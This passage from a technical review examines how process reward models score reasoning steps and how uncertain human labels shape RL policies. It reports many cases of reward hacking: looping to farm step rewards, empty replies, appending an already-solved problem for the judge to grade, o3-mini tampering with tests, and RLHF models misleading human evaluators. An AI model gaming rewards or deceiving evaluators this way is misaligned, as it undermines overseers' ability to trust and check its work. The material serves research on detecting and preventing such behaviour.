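The incentive also depends on how the step scores are combined into a score for the solution. In this table, "unsure" counts as incorrect, and the starting solution contains the hard step and a few easy ones.

| Combining rule | Add an easy step | Leave out the hard step | Replace the hard step with k easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | gains 0.97 | loses 0.60 | pays for any k, and more as k grows |
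| Average | gains a little | gains | pays for any k |
| Product | loses 3% | gains 67% | pays up to k = 16 |
| Minimum | no change | rises from 0.60 to 0.97 | pays for any k |

The table assumes that the PRM doesn't mark down later steps when the hard one is missing. If it does, omission pays less.

When the reward is a sum of positive step scores, adding steps raises it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that learn to "farm" such rewards by repeating early steps that earn partial credit. To counter this, the paper uses a judge to flag circular reasoning and subtracts 0.3 from the reward if the solution loops without reaching the exact answer.

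*Reasoning without Regret* (2025) derives a limit on how large a step reward can be before looping beats finishing. If future rewards shrink by a factor γ at each step, a policy that loops forever and earns r each time collects r/(1 − γ) in total. Finishing is better only if

$$r < (1-\gamma)\,(V^* - \varepsilon)$$

where V* is the value of reaching the answer and ε is the shortfall that the designer is willing to accept. With γ = 0.99, V* = 1 and ε = 0, the limit is 0.01. An easy step worth 0.97 exceeds it almost a hundredfold. Real systems limit the length of a solution, so the policy can't loop forever, but it can still fill the space available.

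In a nine-step solution shown by Cheng and colleagues, the first three steps only planned the work, and the PRM scored them 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. It scored four of the other six steps below zero. Summing credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, so the three planning steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, even though the solution was full of mistakes. Training with summed credit collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

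PURE replaces the sum with a weighted version in which low scores count most:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. In the nine-step example, with T = 1, every step received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most. Training used T = 0.1. PURE reached an average accuracy of 49.3% without any checked answers, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone.

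Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Empty and irrelevant replies appeared at training step 270, because a solution without a low-scoring step gets a high score even if it has no content. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that used only the PRM. They reached 53.3% by using checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

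In the weighted version, many easy steps can also dilute the effect of a hard one. At T = 0.1, a hard step that scores 0.60 has about 40 times the weight of an easy step that scores 0.97. Together the two score 0.61, but the same hard step with 40 easy ones scores 0.78. A true minimum would be 0.60 in both cases.

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, the step that labelers were least willing to accept often sets that score, so the rule for counting "unsure" matters more. In the example, changing that rule moves the solution's score from 0.90 to 0.60 even if every other step is clearly correct.

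An average step score doesn't grow just because a solution is longer, but adding easy correct steps reduces the effect of a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that was 40% the share of steps marked correct and 60% a verdict on the whole solution. The policy learned to break simple arithmetic into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and 39 later. If each version had one wrong step, the share of correct steps would rise from 95% to 97% without any improvement in the reasoning. This reward was the least accurate of the four they compared.

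Another of their rewards divided each step's value by the number of steps, and the policy collapsed its solutions into a single step. This happened because the method compared each step with the average over all steps in all solutions. Suppose one correct solution has ten steps worth 0.1 each, and another has one step worth 1. The average step is worth 0.18, so the ten steps are all below average and the single step is far above it. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they subtracted an average reward once per step, which penalized solutions with more steps.

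*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), an early comparison, also tried using the maximum step score, on the idea that one decisively good step might be enough to produce a correct answer. In the invented example, any solution with one easy step would get 0.97, even if every other step were wrong.

A project can avoid combining step scores. Rahman and colleagues trained a judge that writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution, and only the last verdict becomes the reward. The policy trained with this reward averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. The training needed strict format rules, because without them the policy learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved, and the judge graded that problem instead. The method also gives the policy no direct signal about which step was doubtful.

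### Lowering the reward when the PRM is unsure

The PRM can also be unsure, and several methods lower the reward when it is. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two ways to do this with several reward models. One takes the lowest of their scores. The other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance. Li and colleagues use a similar formula for individual steps, with the PRM's predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ:

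$$r_t = \mu_t - \lambda \sigma_t$$

These penalties measure the PRM's uncertainty, which can be very different from the labelers'. Suppose a PRM has five scoring heads. All five give one step 0.60, because they have learned that about 60% of labelers accept steps like it. They give another step 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, because the training data had few steps like it. Both steps average 0.60. With λ = 1, the first step's score stays at 0.60, although labelers disagree about it, and the second's drops to 0.37.

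In reinforcement learning, penalizing disagreement between heads should discourage the policy from writing strange steps that one faulty head overrates. Taking the lowest score works only if at least one head doesn't overrate the step. If all the heads were trained on the same labels, they may all make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to penalize. The penalty also lowers the reward for correct but unusual arguments.

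Much of the evidence comes from choosing among finished solutions, where the policy can't adapt to the scores. When Qiao and colleagues removed the part of BayesianPRM that shifts weight towards lower scores, best-of-16 accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. Results for the full method varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between training runs, so the benefit is small, though it appeared on all four benchmarks.

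*CoT Entropy* is a way to measure uncertainty in a judge that explains its verdicts. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model write ten critiques of each step, each ending in a verdict on whether the step contained an error. They averaged the probabilities behind the verdicts to get p, the overall probability of an error, and calculated the entropy:

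$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the critiques are evenly divided, so that p = 0.5, H is 1, its highest value. If p = 0.1, H is 0.47.

The test of the measure used 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 11.2% contained an error, with neutral steps counted as correct. When one verdict was right and another was wrong, the wrong one had the higher entropy 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% for the best alternative method. Entropy therefore helps to find unreliable verdicts, but it misses many of them. The judge was also weak. It classified 77.4% of the steps correctly, while a judge that always answered "no error" would have classified 88.9% correctly but found no mistakes.

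Ye and colleagues also divided the uncertainty into disagreement between the verdicts from different critiques and doubt that remained within each critique. The disagreement between verdicts predicted the judge's mistakes almost as well as the total uncertainty did, so they concluded that the mistakes came mostly from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than noise in the labels. The test can't show how much people would have disagreed, because both parts came from the model's own output.

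The paper that proposes CoT Entropy leaves its use in reinforcement learning to future work. Simply subtracting the entropy from the reward would give the policy a higher score for a step that is almost certainly wrong than for one that is probably wrong. For example, if the reward is the probability that a step is correct minus half the entropy in bits, a step with a 20% chance of being correct scores −0.16, and one with a 5% chance scores −0.09. To avoid this, the penalty would have to apply only to steps that the judge considers more likely correct than not.

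*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward when the model's value estimates disagree or when annotators give different ratings. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the annotators were simulated, and the tasks were grid worlds and simulated robots, not written reasoning. The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest, which fails when labelers share a misconception and agree on the wrong verdict. If "unsure" counts as incorrect, the hard correct step in the example already loses reward, and this penalty would lower its reward again for the same doubt.

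### Rewarding a step for admitting doubt

All the rules so far are based on how likely a step is to be correct. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) instead rewards a step for expressing the right amount of confidence. The paper covers models that answer questions about images, some of which don't show enough to support a safe answer. In one example, a user asks about capsules that might be vitamins, but the picture shows no label.

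The policy describes the image, judges whether the description is enough to support a conclusion, and then responds. HumblePRM scores each of these three steps separately. If the policy correctly notes that the capsules have no label and then declares them clearly safe, the description passes and the judgement fails. A comparison model was trained on the same 3,000 examples, but only with the labels on the final responses. Those labels also counted a justified abstention as correct, so the outcome reward didn't penalize the policy for expressing doubt.

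The researchers trained two policies with each reward. They counted a response to an ambiguous image as correct only if the policy declined to answer because the image was ambiguous. They marked both confident answers and confident refusals as wrong.

| Policy | Reward | Accuracy on clear images | Abstained for the right reason on ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | none | 47.42% | 48.66% |
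| | outcome | 54.67% | 48.34% |
| | HumblePRM | 54.08% | 61.55% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | none | 60.08% | 58.97% |
| | outcome | 62.58% | 55.42% |
| | HumblePRM | 63.17% | 63.59% |

HumblePRM made the Qwen policy much better at recognising ambiguity, with almost no loss of performance on clear images. The policy abstained on 4.8% of clear, safe images, compared with 11.7% after outcome training, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse more often. For Gemma, the improvement over the untrained policy was smaller, at 4.6 percentage points.

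The labels and grades all came from models. Image generators produced the ambiguous training pictures, and language models wrote the reasoning, with errors where the researchers asked for them. Three models chose the ambiguous test images by unanimous vote, and one of them, GPT-5.4, also graded the answers. Nobody checked the ambiguity labels or the grades against human judgement. Reddy and colleagues also didn't repeat the evaluations with different random seeds. With 931 ambiguous test images, Qwen's 13-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of images, but another training run might give a different gap.

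The grader's instructions also matter a great deal. In the main test, outcome training didn't change how often Qwen abstained for the right reason. When GPT-5.4 graded the answers with different categories, the rate was 21.8% before training, 72.5% after outcome training, and 91.1% with HumblePRM. HumblePRM did best under both sets of categories, but the two sets aren't directly comparable, and the size of its advantage over outcome training is uncertain.

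The approach suits problems with missing information, such as a diagnosis before the scan or a physics question without a loading limit. In these problems, "the evidence doesn't settle this" can be the correct step, and a labeler can confirm it. A difficult proof, however, may already contain everything needed to judge it. If a labeler answers "unsure" only because the theorem is unfamiliar, rewarding the policy for sounding unsure would teach it to hedge about a correct step.

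## Do uncertain labels favour steps that are easy to verify?

If labelers hesitate over a correct step because it is slow to check, and the reward falls as a result, the policy may learn to write quicker steps instead. The claim is plausible, but it depends on four premises:

1. Labelers doubt hard-to-check steps more than easy ones, even when the hard steps are correct.
2. Their doubt lowers the reward.
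3. The policy can make its steps easier to check without making them more correct.
4. Training is strong enough to find this opportunity and use it.

The evidence is fairly good for the last two premises and weaker for the first. The second depends on how a project treats the label "unsure". If the project gives generous credit to steps labelled "unsure", the policy may learn to write steps that nobody can refute rather than steps that are easy to verify.

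### Hard to check, or just hard?

Experts disagree and abstain more often on harder problems, but a problem that is hard to solve can be easy to check. Factoring 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds. A proper test of the first premise would hold the problem and the correctness of the solution fixed and change only how easy the solution is to check.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, came fairly close to testing this. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. They then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. The judges were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on those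 it wrote before this training, especially on questions the model often got wrong.

This shows that the way a solution is written can by itself make grade-school arithmetic hard to judge. The accuracy figure counts rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones alike, so it doesn't quite show that people doubted *correct* solutions. The time limit also matters, because someone who can't finish reading a long solution in 45 seconds might have no trouble with it in five minutes.

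*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports more direct evidence of evaluators' doubt. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages and rewarded it only for choosing the right answer. The model chose correctly more often, but human approval rose only slightly, if at all. The training did not improve the model's explanations, and these explanations often led evaluators to answer "unsure".

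The labelers were arguably right to hesitate. A correct answer with a poor explanation isn't justified, so their hesitation doesn't clearly show people doubting good reasoning.

People also may not feel doubt when a step is hard to check. Before any reinforcement learning, evaluators in the same study accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers they saw. The olympiad judges in the Open Proof Corpus also overlooked errors but seldom reported doubt. A difficult step can therefore make people either unsure or wrongly confident, and misplaced confidence raises the reward.

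### What doubt costs

Doubt lowers a step's reward most directly when a project counts "unsure" as incorrect. If the project masks the step instead, any loss of reward depends on the score the PRM gives similar steps.

That score may be too high. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. The paper finds that existing PRMs classify too many steps as correct, and it attributes part of the bias to this imbalance. A PRM might therefore reward a policy for a step that labelers would have been unsure about.

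The bias weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. A PRM that can't tell whether an unfamiliar step is correct does best, on average, by predicting the overall share of correct steps, which is about 0.73 here. It would give that score to the step whether it was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning compares solutions with each other, so it still favours the easy step in the earlier worked comparison, which scored 0.97.

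The PRM's score also has to respond to whatever makes a step easier to check. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to reword solutions and add or remove redundant language without changing the reasoning. The scores from two widely used PRMs nearly always changed by less than 0.1. This suggests that clearer wording would do little to raise a policy's score, so the policy would have to change the steps themselves. However, GPT-4o wasn't trying to make the solutions easier to check, and some training methods rescale rewards within a group, which magnifies small differences.

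### Training a model to be checkable

The best evidence for the third premise comes from prover–verifier games, which train one model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In the version that Kirchner and colleagues used, a large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture from earlier provers.
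2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.

The sneaky solutions then become training data for the next verifier, which makes it harder to fool.

The reward that worked best puts doubt ahead of correctness. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, with the solution itself included in the average. For the helpful role, the reward is

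$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four correct solutions and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the rewards are 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The last two solutions are correct but lose 1 each, only because the verifier scored them below average. A wrong solution with a V′ of 0.5 would lose only 0.5. The training deliberately builds in the second premise, using a small model's low scores in place of a labeler's doubt.

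Over successive rounds of training, the human judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training did not use human judgements. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems.

The model trained to produce solutions that are easy to check also solved fewer problems than one that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correct answers, a loss they call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. The models therefore differ in accuracy as well as in how easy their solutions are to check.

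Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator earned reward only if it kept the solver's answer, even when that answer was wrong. It kept the answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game.

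These results support the third premise when the problems are short arithmetic ones and the verifier is a model. Kim and Lee saw the translated solutions become shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people found them easier to judge. They also suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof.

The premise is less likely to hold for advanced work. If a proof relies on a theorem that takes 30 pages to prove, the policy can either cite the theorem, which leaves labelers who don't know it unsure, or include the 30 pages, which take a long time to check.

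### How hard training pushes

Policies readily learn to exploit weaknesses in a reward. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME competition problems with only a PRM's score as the reward, the score rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to stylistic shortcuts. A policy that small would solve few AIME problems anyway, so the low accuracy matters less than the fact that it didn't improve as the reward rose.

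Stronger models also do this. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes training runs in which OpenAI's o3-mini earned reward whenever its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to change the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. Training with a stricter grader that penalized the tampering produced a policy that didn't cheat. *The Policy Cliff* calls the cheating a rational response to an incomplete reward.

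But a policy that can find an exploit won't necessarily learn to write steps that are easy to check, because training favours whatever raises the reward most easily. A policy that earns high scores for empty replies, as Cheng and colleagues' did, doesn't need to write careful, checkable steps. Ease of checking would matter more after a developer had blocked these simpler exploits.

Developers usually fill the gaps left by uncertain step labels by checking final answers, which can make the steps harder to verify. Kirchner and colleagues' model became harder to read when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Combining step scores with answer checks therefore pushes the writing in opposite directions, and which effect is stronger would depend on how much weight each reward has.

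### Three kinds of easier step

Even if the policy does move towards easier steps, the result could be good or bad. Suppose it has to prove that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30 for every whole number n. It could cite Fermat's little theorem, a result about remainders, to show that 2, 3 and 5 all divide n⁵ − n. This is correct, but a labeler who doesn't know the theorem may answer "unsure". The policy could replace the step in three ways:

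| Change | What the policy writes | Does it prove the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pieces | Separate arguments for 2, 3 and 5, the last of which tries all five possible remainders | yes |
| Retreat to routine work | n − 1, n and n + 1 are all factors of n⁵ − n, so it is a multiple of 6 | no, although every statement is true |
| Only looks checkable | The value is 30 for n = 2, 240 for n = 3 and 1,020 for n = 4, so the pattern always holds | no, although the arithmetic is right |

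Most readers would welcome smaller steps, which let more people check the proof and make mistakes easier to find. But splitting a step helps only where the original was hard. When Rahman and colleagues' policy split up simple arithmetic, it gave readers more to check without helping them understand the solution. Kim and Lee's translator made solutions both more structured and shorter, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how easy a solution is to check.

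A model loses ability when it retreats to routine work. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write fast code for graphics chips, gives an example from outside step labelling. Some tasks required the model to combine several operations into one efficient program. The model combined the simple operations but left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to the standard library, although those were the ones worth optimizing. To prevent this, the researchers gave zero reward to any answer that still used the library's operations.

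The same paper suggests that reward hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model, because a shortcut may then be the only kind of answer that gets any reward. A policy that seldom gets a hard step right would likewise succeed far more often on routine steps, even if labelers judged every step perfectly. A retreat to routine steps therefore doesn't by itself prove that uncertain labels caused it.

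PRMs may fail to detect a retreat to easily verified steps. Tiwari and colleagues tested two PRMs, and the scores from one mostly stayed high when a solution was paired with an unrelated problem. In reinforcement learning, the same PRM encouraged very short answers that avoid errors by saying almost nothing, which they call "vacuous safety".

Steps that only look checkable mislead, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that a coding agent could rerun the same test command several times to satisfy a judge that checks for repeated attempts at a fix. Each run is easy to verify but does nothing for the task. The paper's remedy is to add automatic checks for repetition and empty commands. These checks can only subtract reward, so the policy can't gain reward by satisfying them.

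In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned process reward when its critiques matched human-written ones. During long training runs, it learned to repeat the same critique, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. An earlier version of the reward counted only how many of the human criticisms the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques in order to cover them all.

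Kirchner and colleagues saw a more extreme version when the verifier had only about a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute. In one solution to a question about a father's age, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts" and then gave the answer in dollars. They suspect that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all, though they note that poor training settings could be the cause. If something similar happens with people, the risk is greatest where labelers are least able to judge the work.

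*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes PRMs as more vulnerable than outcome rewards to "verbose but vacuous intermediate steps". However, none of these examples links the filler to human uncertainty, and the PRM or judge could have overrated it for many other reasons.

### Steps that are hard to refute

If "unsure" counts as correct, the incentive reverses, and the policy gains from any step that labelers can't fault, including a wrong one.

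For the problem about n⁵ − n, the policy might write that the units modulo 30 form a group of exponent 4, so n⁵ and n always leave the same remainder when divided by 30. The claim about units is true, but it covers only numbers that share no factor with 30, so the argument doesn't apply to n = 2. Someone who knows group theory could spot the gap quickly, but others may see nothing to object to.

Wen and colleagues provide the best human evidence that training can make errors harder to catch. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains on a reward that imitates human judgements. They tested it on two tasks:

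- *Answering questions about a long passage.* The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. One version trained on a reward model built from general user preferences, and another on a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments. The 35 human evaluators had three minutes for each answer.
- *Programming.* A pilot study found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on tests of their own.

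The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts with reliable answers, before and after RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any version.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
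| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators didn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, so the problem was probably the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

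Training also made the incorrect programs harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators turned from reading the code to running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed an evaluator's first test.

Counting doubt as rejection would not have prevented this. The evaluators gave their confidence on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted 50%, or "unsure", as rejection when they measured approval. Approval still rose, because evaluators were fairly confident in their wrong judgments. After RLHF, they gave full confidence to more of the wrong answers to questions and 75% to more of the wrong programs.

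Wen and colleagues also designed the payments to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure". A programmer earned $2 for "unsure", $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one, so someone with no idea would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. Because of these payments, their study can't show how often the evaluators were really in doubt.

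The study also concerns whole answers rather than separate steps. A brief search found no later study that repeats it with human evaluators. Later experiments with PRMs show related behaviour. The second PRM that Tiwari and colleagues tested scored a solution by its last step and encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning.

Splitting a solution into more steps can also make an error harder to find, even when each step is easier to check. When Rahman and colleagues used step verdicts to decide which parts of a solution to reward, without penalizing extra steps, the solutions grew longer throughout training. Their PRM did poorly on the longer solutions and marked few steps as wrong.

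One solution from Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover shows how such an error might look. Two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, when the answer is about 2.9, so they buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. Everything else follows correctly. In a pilot test, human judges caught fewer of these solutions as training went on. But the ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

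### An experiment that would decide the matter

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that changes only the treatment of "unsure" labels and then measures how easy the policy's steps are to check. The closest is probably an experiment by Gadetsky and colleagues, who replaced human step labels with a model's and found that this changed how the policy exploited its reward. But the replacement affected every kind of label, not just the "unsure" ones.

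PRM800K doesn't have the data for a better test. Its neutral label usually marks a correct step that is easy to verify, so changing how neutral labels are counted would mostly test the effect of steps that people have little reason to doubt. A better test would need a new dataset in which at least three people judge each step as correct, incorrect or unsure, and specialists then decide whether the doubtful steps are correct.

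Researchers could then train five PRMs on the same steps from the same starting model. Four would differ only in whether they treat "unsure" as correct, treat it as incorrect, give it half credit or leave it out. The fifth would replace "unsure" with the specialists' verdicts to remove the labelers' doubt. Researchers would use each PRM to train several copies of the same policy, because runs with identical settings can end differently. All the runs should combine step scores in the same way, since the choice of method alone can cause splitting or padding.

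New judges, who don't know which policy wrote a step, would time themselves checking it. Specialists would determine whether it was really correct. Harder problems with known answers would show whether the policy had lost ability. Compared with the policy trained on the specialists' verdicts, each kind of change should leave a different pattern:

| Change in the policy | Time to judge a step | Success on hard problems | Share of wrong steps that judges accept |
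|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pieces | falls | steady or rises | steady or falls |
| Retreat to routine work | falls | falls | steady |
| Steps that only look checkable | falls | steady or falls | rises |
| Steps that are hard to refute | rises | steady or falls | rises |

The judges should also check some whole solutions, because a long chain of quick steps can be slow to check and easy to get wrong.

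The human part of the test would be feasible. Suppose judging a step takes a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. An 80% chance of detecting a six-second difference between two policies would then require about 700 judgements for each labelling rule, or 3,500 in all, which would take about 58 hours. Variation between training runs or harder mathematics would increase that number.

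If the claim is right, steps will be quickest to check when "unsure" counts as incorrect and slowest when it counts as correct. If the times are the same, the intermediate data would show which part of the argument was wrong. Labelers may have been no more unsure about correct steps that were slow to check than about quick ones, or the PRMs may have scored the slow steps as highly as the quick ones. If the scores differed but the policies still wrote similar steps, either training was too weak for the difference to matter, or the policies learned an easier way to raise the reward.

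## Helping labelers decide

If a project can help its labelers reach a verdict, it doesn't have to choose how to count "unsure" labels. It can show them the correct answer, a model's list of possible problems or the result of a formal check. It can also have two models argue until labelers have only a small claim to judge. Some of these aids make people more confident without making them more accurate, so labelers stop marking steps "unsure" but still misjudge them.

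### Showing the correct answer

Several projects, including ProcessBench, gave their labelers a reference solution. The most detailed evidence on how a known answer affects verdicts comes from AI judges, not people. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models judge the 237 physics solutions, first without an answer and then with a reference answer. In the prompt, they certified the reference answer as correct but warned that a correct final answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. In a second experiment, they gave seven of the models a false answer and certified it as correct in the same way.

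| Solutions | Certified answer | Compared with | Change in share flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | the true answer | no answer | +29.9 points |
| Right answer, false step | the true answer | no answer | −8.3 points |
| Wrong answer | the solution's own wrong answer | the true answer | −65.9 points |
| No error | another model's wrong answer | the true answer | +58.0 points |

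The gain in the first row doesn't require reading the solution, only comparing its final answer with the key. A rule that flags every solution whose answer differs from the key would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. The eight judges averaged 0.796 with the certified answer and 0.637 without it. But the rule would miss all 24 solutions that reach the right answer despite a false step, and the judges showed no evidence of improvement on those either. With so few solutions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the judges' performance runs from a loss of 19.6 points to a gain of 3.0.

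When judges were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, their flagging rate was 38.9 points lower than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact wrong step before seeing any answer. The judges passed the solution in 98 of these cases when told its wrong answer was correct, compared with two when they were given the true answer. Stronger judges were no less likely to be misled. Anthropic's Fable 5, the most accurate judge when no answer was shown, flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions in that condition and 19.2% when told the wrong answer was correct.

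When the certificate contradicted a sound solution, 82.9% of the new flags were on a step inside the solution rather than on its conclusion. Using these flags as labels would train a PRM to mark correct steps as wrong. This can also happen by accident, because answer keys can be wrong, as the one for the physics questions sometimes was.

Labelers can reasonably rely on a trustworthy answer to some extent, because a right answer makes a false step much less likely. But a step label based on the answer mostly repeats what outcome supervision already provides. It adds least when bad reasoning reaches the right answer, which is where step labels are supposed to help.

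### Are people swayed in the same way?

Knowing the outcome of a case influences how physicians judge the care. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes*, asked 191 Dutch physicians to rate the care in four written cases. Everyone read the same description of the care, but the outcome was randomly given as good, given as bad or left out. For three of the cases, the table shows the share of physicians who rated the care as adequate.

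| Case | Intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A bad outcome lowered ratings most when the care was good. When the care was poor, a good outcome tripled approval, from 8% to 24%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. This is the medical counterpart of a right answer hiding a faulty step. In the fourth case, where the care was excellent, the outcome made no clear difference.

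van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found the same bias in people whose job is to grade reasoning. Sixty-two supervisors marked trainee doctors who, in every case, had failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. The average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed or failed depending on luck. Writing feedback before marking a second time didn't change the scores. About 97% of the comments concerned the trainee's process, so the supervisors, like the AI judges, explained an outcome-driven verdict by pointing to the steps. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment on medical decisions, reports outcome bias too.

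A brief search found no equivalent experiment with people checking mathematics. The effect might be smaller there, because a labeler can verify a line of algebra without thinking about the final answer. But it might be larger, because an answer key is more reliable evidence than one patient's recovery.

A sensible precaution is to have labelers judge the steps before they see the answer, then judge them again afterwards. When Yeadon and colleagues tried this with AI judges, the judges identified the exact faulty step in 41.8% of faulty solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% without it. But seeing the answer also led them to withdraw some correct flags on solutions that had a right answer but a false step. A project should therefore store both verdicts and send the steps on which they differ to a specialist.

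### Critiques and summaries written by models

After their judges had graded several hundred olympiad proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them a list of possible gaps in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was instructed not to give a verdict. The judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors, but nobody measured their accuracy with and without the lists. The researchers found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts. This makes it unlikely that the judges were copying the model wholesale, but there may still have been a few proofs in which the list missed an error and the judge stopped looking.

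Controlled experiments on other tasks show how much the form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by a model, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The most useful comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence:

- *Search results and quotations only.* Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's own verdict was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, which is no significant difference.
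- *Reasoning and verdicts as well.* Accuracy reached 86% where the fact-checker was right, but people did significantly worse than with no help where it was wrong. Overall they gained nothing significant.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who had become better at the task, the quotations no longer helped. Showing the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, now made people less accurate. Labelers who grade hard proofs are specialists, so they probably resemble the practised group more than the beginners.

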